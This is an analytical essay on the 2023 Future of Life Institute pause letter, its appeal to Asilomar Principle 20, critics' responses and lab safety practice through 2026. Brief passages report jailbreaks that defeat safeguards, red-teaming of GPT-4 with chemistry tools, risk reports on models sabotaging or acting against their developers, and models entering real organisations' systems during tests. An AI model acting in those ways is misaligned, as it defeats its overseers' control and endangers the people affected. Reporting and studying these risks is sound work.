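# The 2023 pause letter's appeal to the Asilomar AI Principles and its critics

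## What did the pause letter take from the Asilomar AI Principles?

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the pause letter), an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked all AI labs to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, eight days earlier. FLI began its case by quoting from the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements on AI research, ethics and long-term issues that came out of a conference it had convened in January 2017. Under the principle it quoted, people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources in proportion to the change such AI might bring. FLI wrote that this level of planning was not happening. Much of the argument over the letter is about whether that was true and what would follow if it was.

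The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others founded FLI, a non-profit, in 2014. Tegmark was its president at the time of the letter. FLI works on large-scale dangers from technology, above all existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The Musk Foundation is a major donor, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The 2017 conference met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. FLI later cited the 1975 meeting as a precedent for the pause it proposed.

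### The 23 Principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) fall into three groups. Numbers 1 to 5, on research issues, cover the goal of research (beneficial rather than "undirected" intelligence), funding for work on AI's beneficial use, exchange between researchers and policymakers, a culture of cooperation, and avoiding races. Numbers 6 to 18, on ethics and values, cover safety, the ability to find out why a system caused harm, the responsibility of designers, privacy, the sharing of benefits, and human control over what people delegate to machines. The last five, on longer-term issues, concern AI that did not exist in 2017, including superintelligence.

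Most of the Principles are one sentence long. They set no deadlines, don't define "advanced AI", and create no body to judge who has met them. At least 90% of the conference participants supported each one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

The pause letter took one of the Asilomar AI Principles, Principle 20, headed "Importance". Its first half is a forecast that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on ...", and its second half is a norm that such AI "should be planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources". "Commensurate" means that the bigger the expected change, the more care is due. The principle doesn't specify how much care is due, who owes it, or when it should begin.

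Researchers interpreted the Principle differently from the start. *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (Conn, 2017) collected their comments for FLI a month after the conference. Bart Selman of Cornell took the Principle as a call for scientists to discuss the issues and work out safety guidelines. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, thought it "impossible to over-prepare" for human-level AI, a view that sets no upper limit on the preparation the Principle might require. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who ran AI-Austin, expected profound change well before AI became "advanced" and wanted planning to start correspondingly early. Toby Walsh, an AI professor, observed that the Principle would still be true of any other society-changing technology, such as the steam engine, social media or fire. His point matters for the letter because a norm that fits every large technology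 gives little guidance about AI in particular.

### The first paragraph, clause by clause

In the letter's opening sentence, FLI writes that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". One supporting footnote lists twelve works, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critical paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Another cites press interviews with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind as evidence that the leading labs acknowledge the danger.

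Several of the cited researchers objected to being associated with the letter. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, co-author of one of the twelve works, told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make existential threats such as nuclear war worse. Tegmark replied that citing people meant only that they endorsed the sentence in question, not the whole letter. That defence is reasonable but limited. Dori-Hacohen's work is compatible with the sentence, but it locates the danger in systems already in use, which a pause on new training would leave running.

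FLI then quotes Principle 20 in full, without its number or heading, and describes the Principles only as "widely-endorsed". It doesn't mention that they came from its own conference, though the phrase links to a page on FLI's website. But in its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), addressed to the United Nations in the same month, FLI introduced itself as the Principles' creator.

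In the third sentence, FLI complains that "this level of planning and management is not happening". It doesn't specify who is failing to plan, just as Principle 20 doesn't specify who should. This could be the labs, governments or both, but FLI probably means both, since it goes on to make demands of each.

FLI mentions labs only in the second half of that sentence, where it describes them as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build and deploy "digital minds" that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control". It gives no footnote for either the claim about competition or the claim about ignorance. It joins both claims to the complaint with the words "even though", so the race is a reason why planning ought to be happening, separate from the lack of planning itself. A reader could accept that the labs were racing and still think that some of them planned carefully.

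FLI uses Principle 20 as a standard that a lab could fail to meet whether its staff had attended Asilomar or never heard of it. The letter never uses the words "ignoring" or "violating", and it doesn't allege that any lab broke a promise to follow the Principles, which it doesn't mention again after the first paragraph. That paragraph certainly implies an accusation against the labs, because they are the only actors in it, but the accusation is of doing too little, which is harder to prove or refute than breaking a rule.

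### The principles FLI did not quote

Other items on the list would have suited the paragraph, in some respects better. Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", tells teams developing AI to "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". It has a definite addressee and a definite kind of conduct, and it speaks directly to the race that FLI describes. Had FLI quoted it, however, the next sentence would have had to allege that particular teams were cutting corners, and that would have called for evidence about each of them. (Principle 18, "AI Arms Race", looks like another candidate from its title, but it covers only lethal autonomous weapons.)

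Principle 21, "Risks", closely resembles Principle 20 but is stricter. Under it, risks from AI "must" be subject to planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact", and it singles out risks that are "catastrophic or existential". Quoting it would have given the letter a stronger verb and a clearer measure, but it would also have put existential risk into the opening lines. FLI seems to have avoided the term. The word "existential" appears in the letter only in footnote titles and signatories' affiliations, and the body uses the phrase "loss of control of our civilization" instead.

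Principle 22 is stricter still, requiring "strict safety and control measures", but only for AI designed to improve or copy itself in a way that could lead to rapid growth. GPT-4 was not designed to do this. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, lists among the model's limitations that it "does not learn from its experience". Principle 22 could have supported a warning about later systems, but it would hardly have applied to the labs' behaviour in March 2023.

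So FLI chose the broadest of the four, the one hardest to disagree with and the least specific about what anyone should do.

None of the 23 Principles mentions a pause, a moratorium or a cap on the size of training runs (the computations in which a model learns from data). Principle 23 comes closest to restricting whether AI is built at all, but it sets a condition on the purpose of the work, not its timing. Under it, superintelligence should be developed "only" in the service of widely shared ideals and for the benefit of all humanity.

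In the 2023 letter, FLI added a rule about timing, that labs should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident" of good effects and manageable risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer before the work begins. Principle 6 of the 2017 Asilomar Principles, on safety, is much milder. It says that systems should be safe throughout their operational lifetime, and verifiably so "where applicable and feasible". The letter also says that the required confidence must increase with the size of a system's potential effects, an idea of proportion that comes from Principle 20.

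### What the letter asks for

FLI's central request was a pause that would be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI. Outside experts would audit and oversee these protocols, which were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted research during the pause to shift towards making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. To argue that the time for a pause had come, it quoted an OpenAI sentence about limiting the growth of compute, the amount of calculation used in training.

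A longer list of requests concerns government. FLI asked for new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic. It also asked for a system of auditing and certification, legal liability for harm that AI causes, public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption it expected.

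The Future of Life Institute (FLI) narrowed the letter's request and conceded some of its critics' points in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said the pause would affect "a very small pool of actors", and would not touch AI research in general or products already on the market. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author of the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, had complained to Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI answered that compute is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but it proposed no number. It also granted that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and said the pause was meant to get the labs coordinating and to gather political will.

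### March 2023 and the signatures

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Willison, 2023). According to OpenAI, the model passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. The letter's phrase "human-competitive" was based on results like these, and a footnote cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The letter is dated eight days after the announcement, but FLI embargoed it, and most people first heard of it on 28 and 29 March.

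Someone shared the embargoed letter on social media, and pranksters added false names to the list of signatories, before FLI was ready to publish it widely. An early draft also wrongly implied that GPT-5 was in training. Wired's story of 29 March, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, at first quoted a version in which the pause would cover "the currently-being-trained GPT-5". An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was not training GPT-5, and the final letter does not contain the phrase.

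FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both signed it, and with the heads of several non-governmental organisations. Other well-known signatories include Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI. Signatories whom FLI had not consulted first saw the text when FLI asked them to sign.

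By the night of 28 March, more than 1,100 people had signed, according to *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. Reuters reported more than 1,800 on 31 March. A PDF copy that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) made on 5 May shows 27,565, and FLI's web page showed 31,810 in 2026. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the letter's early signatories by two MIT students, gives a far higher total of over 50,000 within two months. FLI's count is safer to use because FLI keeps the list and had reason to check it after the false entries.

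It is less certain what people meant by signing the letter than how many signed it. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and limited to people who chose to reply, but it shows that a signature did not always mean agreement with the letter's first paragraph, let alone with FLI's use of Principle 20 there.

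The letter's appeal to the principles therefore has to be judged on its argument, which raises three questions. The first is whether it was true in March 2023 that nobody was planning for advanced AI with enough care. The second is whether, if so, a list of 23 statements from a conference six years earlier obliged anyone to do better. The third is whether a lab that fully accepted Principle 20 would have to conclude that it should stop training for six months, or could instead spend more on safety and continue training.

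## Was it true that AI labs were not planning with enough care?

In the first paragraph of the pause letter, FLI claimed that the labs were in an out-of-control race, that they were building "digital minds", that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control these systems, and that the planning fell short of what the stakes required. Only the last claim depends on Principle 20. Most of the letter's critics accepted some of these claims and rejected others, so each claim needs its own answer.

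### The race

The companies talked of a race before FLI did. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, launched a new version of the Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology. He announced that the "race starts today" in search and said "We're going to move fast" (Goldman, 2023, *The ‘Race Starts Today’ in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*). He also told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*).

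Google was already hurrying to release AI products. In January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described a "code red" at the company over AI products and a proposed "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms. In April, a Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), reported that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, had told her reviewers the previous December that products might not need to score 99 percent on "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias. To launch, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough. It also reported that in March she overruled members of her team who had judged that Google's chatbot, Bard, was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed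 it to senior leaders, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with guardrails and disclaimers.

Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, was even blunter. He wrote in a March email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things Microsoft could fix later. The New York Times saw the email, and a blog post, *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*, reprints part of the newspaper's story. FLI could have cited Nadella's remarks in a footnote, but the Schillace and Gennai stories came out only after the letter. Those two stories confirm the claim but don't show that FLI had good grounds for it at the time.

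"Out-of-control" is a stronger description than "race". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, came close to accepting it when he called the situation "sort of a collective action problem", according to Fortune (2023), meaning one in which each company might prefer a slower pace but would lose by slowing down alone. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards" among the company's concerns. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how changes to the GPT-4 launch would affect this risk, and they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, as would a quieter publicity campaign. OpenAI launched without the extra six months, and described the launch as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. This is probably the best evidence for FLI's adjective, because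 OpenAI had identified and studied the risk before it went ahead.

All of this evidence concerns releases, though. Bard ran on LaMDA, a model Google already had, and OpenAI said it was not training GPT-5. FLI wrote of a race to "develop and deploy", and the record from early 2023 is much stronger evidence of a race to deploy than of a race to develop.

### "Digital minds"

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and co-author of the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, answered FLI's paragraph phrase by phrase on Twitter. She agreed that there was an out-of-control race. But Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* reported that she also wrote that "no one has developed a 'digital mind'" and that nobody was in the process of doing so.

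FLI never defined "mind". If a mind requires consciousness, the evidence FLI cited about GPT-4 doesn't bear on the question, because it concerns performance. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the performance evidence as well. They argued that FLI had taken OpenAI's exam results at face value, although tests designed for humans tell us little about how useful a model is in practice. They called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates a technology's powers and so flatters the companies selling it.

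That was a fair objection to the evidence about GPT-4, which still invented facts and made simple reasoning errors, but it is a poor guide to later models. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, avoids the problem with exams by giving AI agents real paid freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

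These scores don't show that Bender was wrong about minds, but FLI's argument didn't depend on AI having one. Principle 20 is about how big a change AI might bring, and software that can do a large share of paid projects to a professional standard could bring a very big one, whether or not it has a mind. The phrase "digital minds" made the letter easier to criticize without strengthening its case for planning.

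### Understanding, prediction and control

OpenAI's own *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which FLI could have quoted, shows that the company's control over its models had improved but was still unreliable. GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to comply with requests for disallowed content, and it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a standard set of prompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. But the report also says that models remained "quite brittle" after training on human feedback, and that users could still get harmful content with "jailbreaks", inputs written to defeat the safeguards.

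The claim about prediction was half right. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI accurately forecast its loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) and some of its capabilities. But OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (5 April 2023) that, despite extensive testing, it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology.

Bender, by contrast, said the companies could control their products simply by not releasing them the way they did, and that people could understand the systems better if the labs disclosed their training data and design. She meant control over a product, while FLI meant control over a model's behaviour, so both can be right. Google's engineers could not stop Bard from giving advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, but Google could have kept Bard in testing. Bender's argument is harsher on the companies because it treats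 the harm as a result of their choices.

Her remedy works only for harms that depend on a release. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta all confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests, so holding a product back is no longer enough to contain its risks.

### What the labs said they had done

OpenAI's main reply was that it had spent more than six months on safety after it finished training GPT-4. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security, tried to make the model misbehave. One of them connected GPT-4 to a chemistry search engine, a synthesis planner and other tools, and used it to find purchasable chemicals similar to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI noted that someone could use the same method to look for substitutes for dangerous compounds. It used the experts' findings to improve the model, for instance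 by training it to refuse to help make dangerous chemicals.

In the April statement OpenAI added that six months might sometimes be too short. It also called for effective global governance of AI "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". This is close to the wording of Principle 5, on racing, which FLI chose not to quote. In effect, OpenAI conceded that one lab's care would not be enough if its competitors were less careful.

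Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the letter by video link at an MIT event on 13 April. He agreed with parts of its "thrust" and with the need for caution, but did not think the letter was "the optimal way to address it", according to Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported his complaint that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also mentioned the early draft's mistake about GPT-5, which FLI had removed from the final text, and said OpenAI did not plan to train that model "for some time".

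The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports Altman saying that OpenAI was doing other things "on top of GPT-4" that had "all sorts of safety issues" and that FLI had left out. A pause on training wouldn't affect that work, so his remark counts against FLI's remedy. But it hardly undermines FLI's complaint that labs weren't planning with enough care, since Altman was adding to the list of risks that somebody had to manage.

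OpenAI showed that it had planned. But FLI had written that "this level" of planning was not happening, so a lab could plan seriously and still fall short of the level FLI meant.

The evidence about Microsoft is also mixed. On 6 March 2023 the company told the remaining members of its ethics and society team that their team was being closed, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The team had about 30 people in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven. In a recording from that time, the executive John Montgomery tells the team that pressure from Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, is "very very high" to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed".

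Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and said that its overall investment in such work was growing. It said that "hundreds" of its employees worked on AI ethics, according to *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023). Former members of the closed team told Platformer that product designers often didn't know how the rules applied to them, and that the team's job had been to show them. If they were right, Microsoft could have employed more people to work on responsible AI and still have weakened the link between its rules and its products. The closure is good evidence about that link, but it doesn't show that Microsoft's total effort fell.

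### Which harms deserved the care?

The Microsoft team had spent much of its time on ordinary product harms. In one memo, it warned that Bing Image Creator could imitate a named artist so closely that the results were almost impossible to tell from the originals. The team suggested blocking prompts that used living artists' names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking these prompts; Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. At Google, the disputes were over bias scores and a chatbot's dangerous advice. The best evidence that companies planned badly in early 2023 therefore concerns harms from products already in use or close to release, the same harms that critics accused FLI of neglecting.

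Narayanan and Kapoor made the accusation in detail, setting a present harm against each of the letter's speculative ones:

- FLI asked whether machines should flood our information channels with propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that spreading disinformation is much harder than writing it, and that the real problem was people relying on fluent but false answers. The news site CNET had found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles that it drafted with an automated tool.
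- Against the fear that AI would take all the jobs, they set the artists whose work companies had used without credit or payment, and the workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour.
- Against the fear of losing control of civilisation, they set chatbots that leaked confidential details, and the prospect of attackers hijacking AI assistants that can act in the real world.

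A pause on new training would fix none of these, they argued.

Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, the four people credited on *Stochastic Parrots*, published a joint statement on 31 March. They supported several of FLI's recommendations, including watermarks, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says in its summary that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The four wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring "active harms right now" was a privilege some people didn't have.

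This criticism combines a moral claim about priorities with an empirical claim that talk of future dangers draws attention away from present ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who signed the letter, challenged the empirical claim. His *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) points out that two neighbouring fields compete for attention only if the total is fixed. Interest in one may instead increase the total, and some of the increase may go to the other.

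Häggström cites two early studies. Grunewald (2023) found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose over the rest of 2023, after that spring's surge in coverage of existential risk. In an experiment by Friedrich (2023), people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on present harms. Häggström calls the evidence inconclusive, and the first study in particular can't separate the letter's effect from that of GPT-4, which increased interest in AI of every kind.

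The studies make the general charge of distraction look weak, but they provide little evidence about companies, where the two kinds of work may compete for the same jobs. They also don't address Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower warning that exaggerated fears would give companies a reason to restrict access to their models, which would make it harder for outside researchers to find security flaws.

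### Why "commensurate" is hard to apply

Anyone who says that a lab's planning isn't commensurate with the stakes needs an estimate of the stakes, a measure of the planning, and some idea of how much planning those stakes require. In 2023, people largely agreed on the basic facts about OpenAI's testing but disagreed about nearly everything else.

Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to regulate AI applications through product safety and consumer protection. By that standard, six months of testing before a launch might be reasonable, depending on the details, but it seems too little if the danger is human extinction and the company selling the product directs the work. Altman acknowledged a danger of that size on 30 May 2023, when, Fortune reported, he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Judged by his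 own estimate of the danger, OpenAI's April defence was incomplete, because it listed precautions without arguing that they were enough for such a risk.

People also disagree about what counts as care. OpenAI treats gradual release as a safety measure, because real use exposes problems that a lab can't foresee. Someone who shares FLI's fears would see those releases as part of the danger.

The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* compares OpenAI's work with the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. This kind of comparison can show whether a company follows good procedure, but it can't settle the dispute over how much risk to tolerate, because NIST leaves that decision to each organisation.

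A more promising approach, which doesn't require an agreed estimate of the stakes, is to compare companies' decisions with their own assessments. Google's reviewers thought Bard wasn't ready, and OpenAI's forecasters thought a longer delay would reduce a danger that OpenAI had named. Both companies went ahead anyway. FLI's complaint was therefore probably true of some important releases in early 2023. The evidence is much weaker for the training of more powerful models, which the pause was meant to stop.

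### How the claim looks in late 2026

Labs now publish far more about how they manage risk than they did in 2023, when OpenAI listed its precautions. By 2026 outsiders were also checking whether a lab's precautions justified its conclusions. In October 2025 Anthropic released a trial report on the chance that its models might act against its interests in ways that lead to catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic published it alongside an independent review by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in a pilot study of the AI agents they use internally, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

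Outside reviewers often found that the labs' case for safety fell short. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR said it did not think the company had adequately supported this claim. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's later claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their makers didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, Anthropic's planning could become inadequate simply because its models improve.

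Yoshua Bengio, one of the letter's best-known signatories, has grown less patient with the labs. Early in 2026 he said in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In October he urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies, although the letter he signed in 2023 had given those companies a role in writing the safety rules.

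Some of the critics have also changed their views. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote of "fever dreams about AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks). In November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, in which they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan's view is now much closer to the forecast in the first half of Principle 20.

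They still disagree with FLI about where care is needed. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. If they are right, governments, employers and other institutions must do much of the planning that Principle 20 requires, however careful the labs are.

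## How much authority did the Principles lend the letter?

FLI quoted Principle 20 rather than stating the standard in its own words, and by calling the Asilomar AI Principles "widely-endorsed," it told readers that many people had already accepted the standard it was about to apply to the labs. The weight this adds depends on who those people were, how they reached agreement, and what they thought they were agreeing to.

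### How FLI drew up the Principles

Before the 2017 conference, organisers at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage AI from existing reports on its opportunities and dangers. They looked for overlaps, reduced the list to a set of draft principles, and heavily revised the draft after asking invitees for improvements and additions. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new draft, added several principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version. According to FLI, the final list had 23 principles, each with at least 90% support.

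The participants therefore had a real influence on the text, but they were chosen by the Future of Life Institute, which describes its conferences as "invite-only". *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) names just over 150 participants, so 90% would be about 140 people if everyone answered the survey. That is strong agreement within the group, but it is a poor measure of opinion among AI researchers, let alone the public.

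The 90% approval threshold doesn't show that 140 people accepted the whole list, because FLI applied it to each principle separately. If 10% of participants opposed each of the 23 principles, they would average more than two objections per person, so everyone at the conference could in theory have rejected at least one.

A 90% threshold also favours broad wording, because every specific demand gives somebody a reason to vote no. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, defended the vagueness of Principle 1, which calls for "beneficial intelligence". "We hope people will interpret it in many ways," he told Gizmodo. That is a sensible aim for a document meant to start a discussion, but it makes it harder to show later that particular companies have violated the Principles.

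### Who endorsed them

After the conference, the Future of Life Institute put the Principles online and invited others to sign. GeekWire reported more than 800 signatures in January 2017, and the institute's page now shows 5,720. In July 2023, *23 Asilomar AI Principles*, an analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, put the split at almost 1,800 AI researchers and almost 4,000 others, so fewer than a third of the signatories were AI researchers.

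"Widely-endorsed" is a fair description of those numbers, but by early May 2023 the pause letter had nearly five times as many signatures as the Principles.

It matters more whether the people running the labs had signed, because then the Future of Life Institute (FLI) would have been holding them to principles they had endorsed. FLI's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and Jeff Dean of Google among the signatories. It also claims the support of "AI research leaders" at OpenAI and Facebook (now Meta), but doesn't name them. Elon Musk was co-chair of OpenAI when he signed in January 2017, though he left its board the following year. Conn records that Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Yann LeCun of Facebook attended the conference. Attendance alone doesn't show that they supported the Principles, since up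 to a tenth of the participants could have opposed any one of them.

Even Hassabis had not promised anything on DeepMind's behalf. On its page, FLI invites visitors to "demonstrate your support" by signing, which is much weaker than a promise to comply, and the signatories it highlights are people, not companies. Anthropic, another of the leading labs in 2023, didn't exist in 2017.

The letter uses none of this. FLI could have pointed out that the head of DeepMind had endorsed Principle 20 and asked whether his company was living up to it. That would have been a sharper challenge than calling the Principles "widely-endorsed", and a named person could have answered it.

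The Principles' most official endorsement came from California. The State Assembly approved a resolution supporting them on 25 June 2018, and the State Senate did so on 30 August, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018). Nobody in either house voted against it. The resolution's text, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), expresses support for the Principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. The resolution places no duty on anyone, and FLI acknowledged in its announcement that the Principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

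Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) shows that five months after the pause letter, the Assembly voted 74 to 0 for an almost identical resolution and sent it to the Senate. The committee's analysis discusses the May 2023 statement on extinction but never mentions the pause letter, so lawmakers could renew their support for Principle 20 without taking a position on a pause. The analysis also describes the Principles as putting people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, though none of the 23 mentions profits. The committee seems to have read a value it already held into the list, which is easy to do with a text this general.

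### What the signatories thought they were signing

In comments that FLI published alongside the Principles, some signatories expressed views at odds with the pause letter. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, discussed Principle 19, which warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. He agreed with it because, as a scientist, he opposed all unjustified assumptions. "Yet this principle bothers me," he added, because it seemed to him to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon, an idea he thought distracted people from nearer and probably bigger problems. He was much more worried about job losses, and about terrorists programming an AI system to kill, than about a system that decided to kill on its own.

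Roman Yampolskiy supported the same principle for nearly the opposite reason. He pointed out that cryptography researchers assume the worst case by default, and he wanted AI safety researchers to do the same by assuming that AI would become "maximally capable". If they were wrong, the preparation would have done no harm.

Weld had signed the Principles even though his worry in 2017 was much the same as the one critics of the pause letter raised six years later. His signature and Yampolskiy's count equally towards the letter's description of the Principles as "widely-endorsed", but only Yampolskiy's reasoning gives any support to the letter's concern about systems that people cannot control.

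Kay Firth-Butterfield's support for Principle 20 itself didn't depend on AI becoming "advanced", and it is also of limited help to FLI. She blamed poor planning on politics, saying people are bad at thinking long-term "because our civil systems don't encourage it". Her argument is a reason to reform public institutions and to start managing AI already in use, but it doesn't make the next training run especially important.

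### Criticism of the Principles

Critics called the Principles bland from the beginning. Stilgoe and Maynard (2017), in *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, approved of their aims but found them "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie", meaning that nobody would oppose them. Andrew Maynard had been at Asilomar himself.

Other early critics wanted the Principles to require more. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, agreed with Principles 19 and 20 that AI would transform life on Earth, but found the two transparency principles "much too narrow" because they cover only the causes of harm and the reasons for judicial decisions. He wanted transparency about the purpose and means of advanced systems. Such a principle would have helped FLI in 2023, since outsiders can hardly judge whether a lab's planning is adequate without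 knowing what it is building and why.

Gizmodo noted that nobody was responsible for enforcing or updating the Principles, and that developers could violate them without consequences. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference, replied that norms can work without legal penalties. He cited the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States had not joined but, he said, still obeyed for fear of global condemnation. That treaty bans a particular weapon, so other countries can tell when someone uses it. Principle 20's standard of "commensurate care" provides no such test, and it is difficult to organise condemnation when people dispute whether a violation occurred.

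The fullest attack came after the pause letter, in Blue and Hogan's *Getting democracy wrong* (2024). They treat the conference, the Principles and the letter as one process, modelled on the 1975 meeting of biologists. They argue that it promoted FLI's view of the future, kept the public out and strengthened industry's control over AI governance. They also make some precise criticisms of the text, for example that Principle 12 gives people rights over the data they generate but not over data that others collect about them. They draw on Attard-Frost and colleagues' review of 47 AI ethics guidelines, which concluded that competitiveness and secrecy in business undermine principles such as fairness and transparency in practice.

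Their account of who attended is less reliable. They put attendance at more than 1,000, several times the number on FLI's list. They list Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, among the scholars "conspicuously absent", but she is in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, another well-known critic, sat on a panel with Altman, and the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch each had a speaker.

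The complaint about exclusion is still partly right. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, whom Blue and Hogan also name, are not on the list of participants. The public could watch the talks afterwards but had no part in setting the agenda. None of the 23 Principles mentions bias or discrimination by name, while five deal with longer-term issues. Inviting other people might well have changed that balance.

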